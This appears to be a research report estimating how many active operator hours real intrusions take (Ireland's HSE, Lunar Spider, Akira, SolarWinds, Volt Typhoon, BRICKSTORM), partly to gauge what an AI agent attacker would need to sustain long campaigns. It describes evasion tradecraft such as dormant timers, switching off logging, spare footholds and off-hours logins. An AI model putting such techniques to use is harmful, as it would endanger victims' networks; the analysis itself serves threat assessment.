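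Luna Moth's members divide the work within a single session. Palmer describes one person keeping the victim calm on the phone while another controls the victim's computer, with the two coordinating by group message. Each has to keep up with what the other is doing.

Somebody also has to keep track of the cases. ReliaQuest found that the top 10% of Conti's users sent 80% of the messages, and that many of the busiest were active throughout the period. At The Gentlemen, zeta88 appears in 18 of the 22 leaked rooms. Operators could work in short stints partly because managers like these stayed for months and remembered who was assigned to what. This is easier than running an intrusion continuously, because a manager doesn't need to know every account and machine in the victim's network, but it is still a kind of long-term coherence.

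Krebs on Security reports that the Conti ransomware group lost control of countless infected machines through simple oversights, in one case apparently because nobody had paid for an internet domain. Krebs concluded that Conti was highly effective but also remarkably inefficient. It could be both because it had plenty of other potential victims, so forgetting about one did it little harm. Spies who want one ministry's files can't make up for lost access by breaking into a different ministry.

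### What message times miss

Message times record when people talked, and operators may be quietest when they are concentrating on a victim's network. They can also discuss a case in a channel that never leaked, as probably happened often with The Gentlemen. Message counts can also overstate the work, because much of what people say at work has little to do with it. Krebs, who read Conti's chats day by day, found much of the material to be boring chit-chat and shop talk. Dates of particular events, such as the launch of ransomware, deserve more weight than message counts because they don't depend on how much anyone talked.

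The choice of cases probably matters as well, because analysts can most easily reconstruct an intrusion when members name the victim and discuss it heavily over a few days. An operator who worked alone on one network for three months and rarely mentioned it would leave little for them to find.

The evidence for a division of labour is much stronger than the evidence for short stints inside the network. The division of labour appears in the records of five groups, which leaked separately and which several teams of analysts examined. Black Basta and Conti could keep a case going for weeks without any one person attending to it throughout. The evidence for short stints consists mainly of two dated cases and Kroll's estimate of two to three days. In both cases, the long waits came before the operators started on the network or after they had finished with it. Neither case shows how operators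 manage when they return to the same half-explored network for months. Evidence of that has to come mostly from the victims' side.

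## Counting active hours in incident timelines

Victims' records rarely show when an attacker started or stopped working, but they often show the times of individual actions, such as logging in or copying a file. Researchers who study websites have the same problem, because a server records each click but not the minutes a visitor spends reading between clicks. They group clicks into sessions, and grouping the actions in an incident timeline the same way can give a rough estimate of active operator time.

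### From timestamps to sessions

The method has five steps:

1. List every attacker action that has a date or time.
2. Remove the actions that software took by itself.
3. Put the rest in order, and start a new session wherever the gap between two actions exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. Measure each session from its first action to its last, and add up the lengths.
5. Divide the total by elapsed time to get the active share.

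Separating human activity from automated activity takes the most judgement. Regular timing can suggest software. Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, found a spike of page views exactly 18 minutes apart in one set of records, and removed the few users responsible because they were probably programs. Malware that contacts its server on a schedule leaves a similar pattern. Typing mistakes suggest a person. Some actions remain ambiguous because an operator can start a script that then does 50 things in a minute.

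Website researchers also sort actions by user, which doesn't work well for intruders because one attacker may use a dozen stolen accounts and several attackers may share an account. Overlapping work counts only once towards active operator time, so the simplest solution is to merge the actions from all the accounts into a single list.

The remaining choice is the threshold, meaning how long a gap in activity ends a session. Many analysts of web traffic use 30 minutes without a click. Halfaker and colleagues trace this figure to a 1995 study of web browsing, which found an average gap of 9.3 minutes between actions. Its cutoff was 1.5 standard deviations above that average, or 25.5 minutes, which later researchers rounded up to 30.

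Halfaker and colleagues prefer a cutoff of about an hour between sessions. In twelve sets of records, from sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, they found that the gaps between one person's actions usually cluster around a minute and around a day. Gaps of about an hour are relatively rare, which makes an hour a natural cutoff. The best cutoff still ranged from 14 minutes between video games to 335 minutes between questions on Stack Overflow.

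On a busy website, the exact inactivity threshold for ending a session may not matter much. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) used a threshold of one hour and got similar results with 30 and 90 minutes. Intrusion records are much sparser. An average case in Huntress's older ransomware data had 18 actions. If an attacker spread these evenly over 17 hours, they would be an hour apart. A 30-minute threshold would make each action its own session with no length, giving a total of zero active hours, while a four-hour threshold would produce one session of 17 hours.

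A less extreme example, also invented, has ten actions by an operator and one event caused by software:

| Time | Event | Gap since the operator's last action |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Operator logs in | – |
| Day 1, 09:10 | Operator lists the network's servers | 10 minutes |
| Day 1, 09:25 | Operator tries a stolen password | 15 minutes |
| Day 1, 10:40 | Operator logs in to a second machine | 75 minutes |
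| Day 1, 11:00 | Operator opens a shared folder | 20 minutes |
| Day 1, 14:00 | Operator opens another folder | 3 hours |
| Day 1, 14:20 | Operator starts copying files | 20 minutes |
| Day 1, 17:20 | Copying finishes | (software) |
| Day 3, 20:00 | Operator logs in again | 53 hours 40 minutes |
| Day 3, 20:25 | Operator opens a third folder | 25 minutes |
| Day 3, 22:30 | Operator creates a new account | 2 hours 5 minutes |

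A 30-minute threshold gives five sessions, lasting 25, 20, 20, 25 and 0 minutes, for a total of 1.5 hours. Elapsed time is 61.5 hours, so the active share is about 2%. A four-hour threshold gives two sessions, lasting 5 hours 20 minutes and 2 hours 30 minutes. The total is then 7 hours 50 minutes, and the active share is about 13%.

The true figure could be near either estimate. The operator may have spent the 75 minutes before 10:40 studying the list of servers, or may have been away from the keyboard. The log doesn't show which, so it makes sense to report both results.

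Attributing automated activity to an operator can distort the estimates even more. Counting the end of the copying as an operator's action would add three hours to the longer estimate. If the log also included malware contacting its server every few minutes, and an analyst failed to remove those contacts, the whole period would count as one unbroken session with an active share of 100%.

A smaller problem is that, with a 30-minute threshold, the final action in the log forms its own session and adds nothing to the total, although it must have taken somebody at least a few minutes. Adding ten minutes to every session would raise the shorter estimate from 1.5 hours to 2 hours 20 minutes.

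### The attack on Ireland's health service

PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) gives a timeline of the eight-week intrusion into Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE). It draws on a forensic investigation by an incident-response company that the HSE hired on the day of the ransomware attack.

| Date in 2021 | Activity |
|---|---|
| 18 March | An employee opens an infected spreadsheet |
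| 23 March | The attackers secure lasting access to the employee's workstation |
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two common attack tools on the workstation |
| 1 April–6 May | Investigators find no significant activity |
| 7 May | The attackers explore the network, reach the HSE's servers and use powerful accounts for the first time |
| 8 May | They enter two hospitals' systems |
| 9 May | They enter a third hospital |
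| 10 May | They enter two more hospitals |
| 11 May | They enter a sixth hospital after many failed logins |
| 12 May | They enter a seventh hospital and browse files in three of the hospitals |
| 13 May | They browse files on the HSE's own systems |
| 14 May | They launch the ransomware at about 01:00 |

(The Irish Times dated the step to secure lasting access to 25 March. PwC's date is probably right, because it had the forensic findings.)

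Eleven dates have some activity, eight of them in the last eight days. The investigators found nothing significant during 36 days in the middle, or 63% of the campaign. The first dated browsing of files came two days before the ransomware, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that criminals spent eight weeks accessing sensitive data.

On 13 May, before anyone at the HSE knew it was about to lose its systems, its security supplier warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 machines, going back to 7 May. This supports 7 May as the start of the final burst. The attackers also worked through the weekend, entering three hospitals, which fits the evidence from Conti's chats that the group expected its intruders to be available at weekends.

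The timeline gives a clock time for only one of the attackers' actions, the launch of the ransomware, so a threshold of minutes or hours can't be applied. The best available method is to count active days and assume a number of hours for each. Eleven active days of eight hours each would come to 88 of the 1,368 elapsed hours, or about 6%.

Two of those shifts need correcting. The only action recorded on 18 March was the employee's, since the attackers had sent the email two days earlier, so that date should count for zero hours. On 14 May the attackers launched the ransomware about an hour after midnight, so that date should count for roughly one hour. The other nine dates give 72 hours, which brings the total to 73 hours and the active share to 5.3%.

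About 57 of the 73 active hours fall in the final week, taking up about a third of it. The first 50 days contain two shifts, or just over 1% of the time, so the overall average of 5.3% doesn't describe either period well.

Eight hours a day is a guess, and the real number could be higher because several operators may have taken turns. If somebody was active around the clock on each of those dates, the total would be 217 hours, or 16% of the campaign. If the attackers worked only two hours a day, it would be 19 hours, or 1.4%.

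The number of machines the attackers compromised makes the lowest estimate look doubtful. PwC reports 180 across eight organisations, apparently almost all from 7 May onwards. At two hours a day, the attackers would have needed to take over a machine every five minutes, or every 19 minutes at eight hours a day. Tools that act on many machines at once could make either pace possible, but the final week looks more like full-time work than a series of short visits.

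The attackers' activity in the quiet weeks is less certain than in the busy one. The HSE didn't collect its logs centrally, the ransomware destroyed the server that held its antivirus alerts, and staff restored or rebuilt some machines before the investigators could examine them. The attackers may well have logged in during April without leaving evidence that survived.

Only a large amount of hidden work would change the overall picture. To raise the active share to 20%, the attackers would have needed about 200 more hours, or five and a half hours on each of the 36 quiet days. PwC calls their methods noisy, and 200 hours of such careless work would probably have left some sign.

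The choice of start date also affects the result. The investigators found other HSE workstations that the same phishing group had infected, the earliest on 24 November 2020, but found no evidence that those infections contributed to the ransomware attack. Counting from that date would make the campaign 171 days long, and the same 73 active hours would be under 2% of it. The investigators also concluded that one group gained initial access and a second group carried out the attack. PwC doesn't give a clear date for the hand-off, so some of the March activity may be the work of people who had no part in the final week.

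### Seven active days in nearly two months

The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes a later and much better documented intrusion, which began in May 2024 when someone opened malware disguised as a tax form. The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed reconstructions of real intrusions, linked the malware to Lunar Spider, a criminal group that specialises in gaining initial access to networks. The attackers kept intermittent access for nearly two months, until defenders removed them. They stole data but never launched ransomware.

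The analysts had network traffic recordings and detailed machine logs, so a gap in this timeline is better evidence of inactivity than a gap in the HSE timeline.

About an hour after the infection, a series of commands collected information about the machine and its network. The DFIR Report's summary attributes them to the attacker, but the malware's code contains nearly the same series, so software probably ran them, although an operator could have told it to. The first likely sign of a person came about six hours after the infection, when someone opened a remote-control connection to the machine.

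On day 3 the operators browsed the machine's files and found an administrator's password in plain text. On day 4 they explored the network, spread to several servers, stopped for about five hours, then tried to spread to another. On day 5 they logged in to two more servers and returned around 12 hours later to replace a piece of malware.

The intruders then did nothing by hand for two weeks. On day 20 they started copying files out. On day 26 they collected passwords from a backup server, and on day 28 they scanned the network for other machines. They still had access for another month or so, but The DFIR Report records no further hands-on activity in that time.

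The operators' mistakes help show which actions they performed by hand, because a script can contain errors but doesn't usually correct them. On day 4 they left out a required option while trying to spread to a server. They also failed to open a file they had just created, and tried several ways of giving themselves permission. On day 20 they mistyped the name of a drive and then used an incomplete username for their own storage server, and they corrected both mistakes within minutes.

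The DFIR Report gives enough timings to estimate the work on day 4. The operators first tried to spread about an hour after they began exploring, tried a new tool six hours later, and explored again at least 45 minutes after that, a span of about seven and three-quarter hours. Subtracting the five-hour pause leaves two and three-quarter hours. A four-hour threshold would exclude the pause, but a six-hour threshold would count it as active time and nearly triple the estimate for the busiest day.

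On day 5, the operators were active at two times about 12 hours apart, which does not fit an eight-hour shift well. One person may have worked a very long day, two people may have taken turns, or the operators may have worked for a few minutes in the morning and a few more at night.

The theft on day 20 is easier to interpret. The copying took 9 hours 46 minutes, but the operators' only recorded work was installing the tools, correcting their mistakes and starting the transfer. Somebody may have checked on it occasionally. Counting the whole transfer as active time would still add almost ten hours for what may have been less than one hour of work.

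One program the operators installed on day 4 contacted its server every 250 seconds, or about 346 times a day. A chart that included those contacts would show constant activity, even during the weeks when nobody appears to have been working.

Seven active days at eight hours each come to 56 hours, or 3.9% of the elapsed time if the intrusion lasted 60 days. At two hours a day, which is closer to the documented work on day 4, the total would be 14 hours, or about 1%. If elapsed time were counted only to day 28, after the last hands-on action, the same 56 hours would be 8.3% of it.

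The order of events in the Lunar Spider case was almost the reverse of that in the HSE attack. The HSE's attackers had access for a long time before the difficult part, and did most of their visible work in the final week. In the Lunar Spider case, the difficult part came early, and four of the seven active days were in the first five days. An AI agent in the position of the HSE's attackers would need to do little but maintain access through the long gap. In the Lunar Spider case, it would have to return after two weeks knowing where the valuable files were.

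### Intrusions that last hours or days

Ransomware attacks that finish within a few days leave much less time for long gaps in operator activity. The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* describes one from July 2025, in which an administrator installed a fake copy of a network-management program. Malware ran by itself for about five hours before the attackers began exploring the network. They worked on each of the next two days as well, copied out more than 75 gigabytes of data, and launched Akira ransomware about 44 hours after the infection.

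Three eight-hour shifts would total 24 hours, or 55% of the elapsed time. Even if someone worked continuously after the first five hours, the total couldn't exceed 39 hours.

Merging activity from different accounts can help analysts avoid overestimating the number of attackers. In this case, the attackers switched between nine accounts during one part of the operation, so an analyst who treated each account as a person could infer a much larger team. The attackers also did the same task both manually and automatically, querying a store of backup passwords three times through remote desktop sessions and once through a script.

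Two days after launching the ransomware, the attackers came back and encrypted another part of the network. Including that visit makes the campaign about 92 hours long, with four active days. Active hours rise from 24 to 32, but their share of the elapsed time falls to 35%, because the visit adds only one eight-hour shift of work to about two more days of elapsed time.

The same campaign had faster cases. OffSeq's *From Bing Search to Ransomware*, which summarises The DFIR Report's *Flash Alert* (2025), gives a range of 9 to 44 hours between first access and ransomware. The nine-hour case is presumably the one that the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom investigated, since The DFIR Report describes only two intrusions in detail. In that case, the attackers' remote-control tool arrived after 40 minutes, leaving at most about eight hours and 20 minutes for hands-on work.

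Huntress's 20-hour average for 2025 falls between these two cases, so neither is very unusual. Black Hat MEA's *A ransomware speed record* describes an even faster case, in which the security company Barracuda saw an Akira attack go from first access to full encryption in three hours.

The table compares the five cases. The estimates assume two to eight hours of work on each active day, except that 14 May counts as one hour in the HSE case and no estimate exceeds the length of the attack.

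| Case | Elapsed days | Active days | Estimated hours | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish health service, 2021 | 57 | 10 | 19–73 | 1–5% |
| Lunar Spider, 2024 | About 60 | 7 | 14–56 | 1–4% |
| Akira, 44 hours | 1.8 | 3 | 6–24 | 14–55% |
| Akira, 9 hours | 0.4 | 1 | 2–8 | 22–89% |
| Akira, 3 hours | 0.1 | 1 | 2–3 | 67–100% |

The active share rises steeply as campaigns get shorter, but part of that rise comes from the assumptions. Assuming at least two hours of work in a three-hour attack makes the active share at least two-thirds. Short attacks also cannot include week-long breaks.

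The total hours are better evidence because a short attack's active hours cannot exceed its length, whatever shifts the attackers worked. Attackers broke into a network and encrypted it in at most nine active hours in one case and three in another. The HSE campaign lasted about 150 times as long as the nine-hour attack but took an estimated 73 active hours, only about eight times as many. Even round-the-clock work on every active date would make the total only 24 times as many. The HSE attackers presumably needed some of the extra hours to get through the systems of several hospitals, but most of the difference in calendar length was time without visible work.

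A week-long intrusion can have long gaps too. The security company Anvilogic summarises another case from The DFIR Report in which the attackers stopped on day two and resumed on day six. Five cases are too few to say how quickly the active share usually falls as campaigns get longer.

### Errors in both directions

The count of active hours will be too low if logs are missing or attackers have removed other evidence. In the Lunar Spider case, the operators deleted more than half of the files and tools they had brought onto the victim's machines. The analysts still recovered a good deal, but an investigator with poorer records might have missed whole sessions.

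The time attackers spend reading is also hard to measure. In the 44-hour Akira case, the records show that the attackers opened backup logs in a text editor, but not how long they spent reading them. For similar reasons, Halfaker and colleagues treated the length of a Wikipedia editing session as a lower bound on the time the editor spent.

The biggest risk of overcounting comes from assuming that operators worked a full shift on each day they were active. The Lunar Spider operators' known actions on day 26, when they collected passwords, could have taken a few minutes, and nothing in the timeline suggests they needed eight hours. Analysts also overcount if they mistake long transfers and automatic commands for hands-on work, or if they allow such long gaps between actions that meals and naps count as work.

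The two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out. Poor records cause undercounting mostly in quiet periods, because a single missed login may be the only trace of a day's work. Assuming a full shift causes overcounting on days with only one or two known actions. The HSE timeline probably has more undercounting, and the Lunar Spider timeline more overcounting.

The active share would stay small in both long cases even with fairly large counting errors. If the Lunar Spider analysts had missed ten full working days, active time would rise from 56 hours to 136, but the active share would still be 9%. The share is much less stable in a short attack, where one more active hour out of nine elapsed hours raises it by 11 percentage points.

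The number of active hours is far less certain than the active share suggests. The attackers were mostly absent whether the share was 1% or 5%, but for the HSE those shares mean 19 and 73 hours of work.

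## What happens between working sessions

Investigators found no significant activity for 36 days in the middle of the attack on Ireland's health service. The attackers may have checked on the network every few days without leaving a trace, or they may have forgotten about it until May. How much a gap like that would matter to an AI attacker depends on what the attack required during that time.

Three things could be happening between working sessions, and only the third requires attention from a person or an AI agent. In idle waiting, nobody is watching the victim and no software is working there for the attackers. In automated monitoring, software keeps up contact, records passwords or copies data, but nobody looks at the results until later. In attentive monitoring, a person or an AI agent follows events at the victim and is ready to change the plan.

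Most gaps have one of six causes, and some of them require much more of the attacker than others.

| Cause of the gap | What has to continue | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access awaits a buyer or a free operator | A foothold or a stored password | None until someone takes it up |
| Attackers wait for night or a weekend | Nothing | A clock, and a check before acting |
| Data is copying | The transfer | An occasional check |
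| Attackers need something to happen at the victim | Usually software that reacts to the event | Depends on the event |
| Malware lies dormant on purpose | A timer | None |
| Access is itself the goal | Working accounts or backdoors | Repeated visits, possibly for years |

### Waiting for a buyer or a free operator

A network can sit untouched while the people who will attack it wait for access. The median hand-off in Mandiant's 2025 data took 22 seconds, so this wait has almost vanished in the typical case. Kutscher explains that access brokers increasingly install the next group's preferred malware, or a tunnel for it to use, during the first infection. The next group then has everything it needs when it first connects.

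These arrangements have also become more common. In 2025, 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases began with an earlier break-in by a different attacker, up from 15% in 2024.

Faster hand-offs make little difference to the length of months-long intrusions. The median hand-off in 2022 took more than eight hours, but eight hours is only 0.6% of the 1,368 hours in the Irish case, too little to explain a long gap. Long waits come from unusual cases, like the Trickbot infections that Ryuk's operators activated weeks or months later, and the median doesn't show how common those still are. A group that can start within seconds may also take a week to get to a victim if it has 30 others.

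Some of the waiting may now happen outside victims' networks. In 42% of Sophos's cases, investigators concluded that attackers had used compromised login details but couldn't tell how the attackers had got them. Sophos notes that a broker or password-stealing malware could have taken the details long before anyone used them. If investigators start counting at the first login, the elapsed time will leave out this kind of wait, such as the 220 days for which the Brazilian manufacturer's login circulated.

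None of this needs a mind, because the buyer has no earlier work on this victim to remember.

### Waiting for the night

In Sophos's full report, 88.10% of ransomware launches and 78.85% of data thefts took place outside business hours in the victim's local time. Sophos describes normal working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, so 118 of the week's 168 hours, or 70%, fall outside them. Even attackers who chose their times at random would launch about 70% of their ransomware outside business hours.

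Attackers launched ransomware outside business hours much more often than chance would predict. If launch times had been random, about 30% would have fallen within business hours, but only 12% did, a shortfall of about three-fifths. For data theft, the shortfall was under a third.

Published figures for the share of data theft outside business hours differ. Sophos (2026), the company's own press release, gives 79%, while MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), a republished version of the release, gives 65%. The full report supports 79%. The difference matters because 65% is below the 70% baseline. If it were correct, thieves would have been slightly more active during business hours than chance predicts, and there would be no sign that they waited for those hours to end.

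Even the ransomware figure doesn't prove that attackers waited, because attacks often begin late at night too. In 321 cases of several kinds since 2023, Sophos found that 37.1% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share expected by chance. At that point the attackers hadn't had time to wait inside the network. Some were probably working normal daytime hours, since 11 p.m. for the victim is 7 a.m. eight time zones to the east.

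There is little sign that attackers hold out for weekends either. Ransomware launches fell almost evenly across the days of the week, with a slight bump on Thursdays and Fridays. (The Irish launch, at about 01:00 on a Friday, fits both patterns.)

An attacker who is ready at 8 a.m. but wants to launch after the staff go home at 6 p.m. has to wait ten hours. That is half of Huntress's 20-hour average for ransomware attacks, but less than 1% of the eight weeks in the Irish case. The attacker can sleep during the wait, as long as someone checks before the launch that nothing important has changed.

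### Copying data and waiting for the victim

Copying data takes time but little attention, as the nearly ten-hour transfer in the Lunar Spider case showed. An AI agent in the same position would need an alert if the transfer failed, which ordinary software can provide.

Attackers sometimes have to wait for someone at the victim organization to act before they can continue. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram et al., 2025), a Mandiant analysis of suspected Chinese espionage, describes malware that recorded administrators' passwords as they logged in to a server-management system. If no administrator logs in for a week, the malware collects nothing, and the operators have no reason to be active during that time.

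Waiting for people to act can be harder to automate when the event is less predictable than a login. An attacker who wants to steal merger documents has to recognise that the merger talks have started, probably by reading somebody's email. The wait then requires the attacker's attention, even if only for a few minutes a day.

### The SolarWinds operation

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. State-backed attackers got into the company's network and hid a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, in Orion updates that thousands of customers installed. The operation is an unusually useful example because several organisations independently dated its phases, which include most of the causes of waiting.

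Estimates of how long the SolarWinds intrusion lasted vary because sources date its start differently. The first public analysis of SUNBURST, on Google Cloud's site, put the possible start in spring 2020, about eight months before the discovery that December. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* moved the start back to September 2019. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued the company for misleading investors, and its *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the attackers first connected to the network in January 2019. The SEC's notice announcing the case, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023), calls the intrusion a "nearly two-year long cyberattack".

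The elapsed time roughly tripled between the first analysis and the lawsuit, although the attackers had done no more work in the meantime.

| Date | Event | Who or what was at work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | First access, as the SEC alleges | People |
| 4 September 2019 | First access in SolarWinds' own timeline | People |
| September–November 2019 | Attackers test whether they can insert code into Orion | People |
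| December 2019–February 2020 | No known changes to Orion | People, mostly elsewhere |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers start inserting SUNBURST | People, then software |
| Late March 2020 | Customers start receiving it | SolarWinds and its customers |
| About two weeks after installation | SUNBURST lies dormant | A timer |
| Roughly April 2020 | Attackers choose victims and prepare further malware | People, outside the victims' networks |
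| From about May 2020 | Attackers work inside selected networks | People |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems | People |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack | – |

The test phase started quickly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the first known test came on 12 September, eight days after the first access in SolarWinds' timeline. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the tests continued through November. (The SEC dates the start of the trial run to November, but SolarWinds found apparent test changes in its October release, so the earlier date is probably right.)

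Nothing else is known to have happened to Orion until 20 February, a gap of at least eleven weeks. The attackers were working on other parts of the operation during that time. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that they acquired most of the operation's internet infrastructure between December 2019 and March 2020. The SEC alleges that they also started copying SolarWinds employees' email in about December. They probably did want to see whether anyone noticed the tests, and an analyst with only the Orion records might conclude that they had stopped work to find out.

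After inserting the backdoor, the attackers had to wait about five weeks for SolarWinds to publish the update and for customers to install it, and they could do little to hurry the process. Once installed, SUNBURST did nothing for at least two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021), or for up to two weeks, according to Google Cloud's page. Either way, the attackers had programmed the delay in advance, so nobody had to keep deciding to wait.

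Choosing victims, by contrast, required somebody to decide which organisations were worth the effort. Microsoft estimates that the attackers spent about a month choosing them and preparing separate malware and control servers for each. It inferred this from the gap between the end of the dormant period that followed the late-March release and the first signs of further activity on customers' machines in May and June. The attackers could have worked full-time throughout that month or for only a few days of it.

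According to the SEC, nearly 18,000 customers received the altered software, but the attackers followed up on only about 100 of them. Microsoft likewise found that most of the infected machines it examined contacted the attackers' first server but showed no significant activity after that. A customer that installed the update in late March and removed it in December had a backdoor for more than eight months, but unless it was one of those 100 or so, the attackers probably spent no active time in its network.

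Those customers are an extreme example of how calendar length can mislead about operator effort. Their infections lasted thousands of years combined, but needed only a working server and no human attention. The 100 selected victims required much more attention, so an incident count that mixed the two groups would not describe either one accurately.

### Access as the goal

Some attackers wait because they mainly want access. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners, concludes that the group wanted to be in position to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States.

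Volt Typhoon kept access to some victims for at least five years. After obtaining working accounts, it showed little activity beyond exploring the network. It rarely used malware at that stage and relied mainly on real employees' and administrators' accounts to get back in, so in many of these networks the group may have had no software running between visits.

CISA reports that the group returned to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still worked and sometimes to improve it. It probably copied the password database from three of one victim's main directory servers over four years. It took another victim's database twice in nine months, and investigators saw it collect passwords from a third at regular intervals.

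Suppose the group spent a full eight-hour day on each of the three servers. That would be 24 of about 35,000 hours, or less than 0.1% of the four years. Adding a two-hour visit every week would bring the total to about 440 hours, or 1.3%. The real numbers could be higher, because the group also deleted some logs to hide its activity, but the active share would be very small even with a generous allowance for upkeep.

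Volt Typhoon was waiting for an event that would be in the news, so its operators didn't have to watch a water company's network to find out about it. They did have to make sure that their access would work when the event happened.

BRICKSTORM, the backdoor with the 393-day average dwell time, is harder to classify because its users broke in to collect information. The suspected Chinese groups behind it have targeted law firms, technology companies and providers of outsourced services. Yoder and colleagues report that the groups were often interested in the email of particular people, including software developers, system administrators and those whose work related to Chinese economic or espionage interests.

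In September 2025, the security company Volexity investigated a BRICKSTORM intrusion and found that the attackers had periodically accessed a file-storage device (The Hacker News, 2026). They started the malware there by hand each time they needed it (HEAL Security), so it wasn't running between visits. In the same campaign, they set BRICKSTORM to start automatically on a service provider's firewall.

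Some visits could be short. Yoder and colleagues print a log in which the attackers copied an entire virtual server in about four and a half minutes and deleted the copy 28 minutes after they began. They presumably took passwords or files from it first. A defender could easily miss half an hour of work in a 13-month intrusion.

Operators' working hours also limit how much of the week they are active. The BRICKSTORM operators who copied servers were mainly active between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Microsoft found that the SolarWinds attackers introduced their second-stage malware between 08:00 and 17:00 UTC. Both windows are nine hours long, about the length of an office day. A team that worked those hours on weekdays only would be active for at most 45 of the week's 168 hours, or 27%.

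Over 393 days, that limit is about 2,500 hours, compared with 9,400 hours of dwell time. It's still far too loose to be an estimate. It's also based on only two kinds of action, and operators could have done quieter things, such as reading email, at other times.

### Upkeep, collection and restraint

It would be easy to conclude from all this that the gaps are empty. There are three good reasons for doubt.

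Attackers lose access if they don't maintain it, because people change passwords, companies replace equipment, and logins expire. In a phishing case that Sophos describes, the attackers could still use a stolen login session nearly a week later without triggering another security check. Those sessions last 90 days by default in Microsoft's login system, so an intruder who depended on one for 393 days would need to renew it at least four times.

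Attackers can reduce the risk by keeping spare ways in. BRICKSTORM's operators typically used one infected device for hands-on work and kept two or more others as backups. Stolen passwords can serve the same purpose. ReliaQuest's *The Scent of Stealth* describes a 2023 intrusion at a manufacturing company, which ReliaQuest attributes to Chinese state interests. During a burst of activity in late April, the attackers took a password database covering more than 1,200 accounts. The company tried to contain the intrusion, but in mid-May the attackers came back with a different account, whose password had probably been in the stolen database, and started copying files from a second server.

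The attackers didn't have to do anything to keep their access between the two bursts, because they already had the passwords and enough of them still worked. It's less clear that they were inactive, because ReliaQuest found that some affected machines weren't sending logs to the company's monitoring system in April, and the company only fixed this by May.

Upkeep probably adds few hours in most campaigns. Four hours a month for 13 months would be 52 hours, or about 0.6% of BRICKSTORM's average dwell time. Upkeep adds more to the coherence an attacker needs, because the attacker has to do the work before the access fails and find out what has changed since last time. A calendar reminder could handle the timing, but working out why an account has stopped working, and whether trying another would be safe, takes some judgement.

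Spies may also collect information steadily while the network looks quiet. The SEC alleges that the SolarWinds attackers copied about 7 million emails from more than 70 employees in about a year. That averages around 19,000 a day, so software must have done the copying. Kutscher describes attackers using the built-in recording features of network equipment to capture data and passwords as they pass through, without going any deeper into the network. In both cases, the monitoring is automated at least until someone reads the results.

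Choosing what to collect is less automatic. The people worth spying on change as they move jobs or start new projects, so an attacker who set up the copying in January and never revisited it would slowly collect more of the wrong things. It isn't known how often the SolarWinds or BRICKSTORM operators revised their choices. Doing so every month would take little work but would depend heavily on what they had already read.

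Finally, staying quiet is a decision. Microsoft thinks the SolarWinds attackers considered their backdoor too valuable to risk, and took care to keep the discovery of later malware from leading defenders back to it. They also had working backdoors at thousands of organisations and left nearly all of them alone. Volt Typhoon may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's normal working hours, so that the logins wouldn't look odd. (This is the opposite of what most ransomware crews do, and it would create gaps every night and weekend.)

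A rule such as "don't log in at night" usually takes little effort to maintain, because the operator doesn't have to rethink it every evening. It takes more effort when an exception might be worthwhile. For example, an operator who learns on a Saturday that the victim is about to replace a server has to weigh the risk of an unusual login against the risk of losing what is on the server.

### How much attention the gaps contain

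The clearest evidence of attentive monitoring comes from a BRICKSTORM case. After the victim started an investigation, the attackers put a new copy of the backdoor on an internal server, with a timer set to keep it silent until a date months ahead. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the attackers were actively watching the victim and adapting. That seems right, because a delay of several months makes most sense if the attackers expected investigators to search the network and eventually leave, though the timing could be a coincidence.

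Once the timer was running, the attackers could have ignored the victim for months. The case is therefore evidence that they were paying attention at one important moment, and probably in the days before it, but only weak evidence that anyone was watching throughout the intrusion.

The SolarWinds attackers were also well placed to learn whether the company suspected anything, because the email they copied included that of IT and security staff. In June 2020, a US government agency told SolarWinds that its trial copy of Orion was contacting websites for no known reason, and the attackers removed SUNBURST from the company's systems the same month. Microsoft suggests that they had reached enough interesting victims by then. They may instead have read about the agency's complaint and removed SUNBURST in response, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

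Evidence of idle waiting is usually weaker still, because it consists of a lack of recorded activity. That is fairly convincing for the Lunar Spider intrusion, where analysts had detailed logs, but less so for the most careful state groups. Microsoft found that the SolarWinds attackers switched off some event logging before periods of intensive work and turned it back on afterwards, so their busiest hours could look quiet in the logs. Yoder and colleagues report that BRICKSTORM's operators moved around networks in ways that produced little or no security data.

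Across SolarWinds' 18,000 affected customers, nearly all of the time was automated contact that nobody was watching. Volt Typhoon's intrusions were probably idle most of the time, because the group's accounts needed nothing running on the victim's machines and CISA saw little activity beyond exploration and upkeep. Gaps of more than a few days in criminal intrusions are probably idle or automated too, since ransomware crews have other victims and no use for a company's email until they are ready to extort the company.

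Activity between working sessions is most uncertain in the BRICKSTORM intrusions. The operators came back periodically, maintained spare footholds and noticed at least one investigation, but the intrusions lasted long enough that they could also have neglected them for months. Their tools were also changing. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) found that another suspected Chinese group had been using a flaw in Dell backup software since at least mid-2024 to keep its access, and had deployed both BRICKSTORM and a new backdoor. Writing the new backdoor took effort, though perhaps not from anyone who was following a particular victim.

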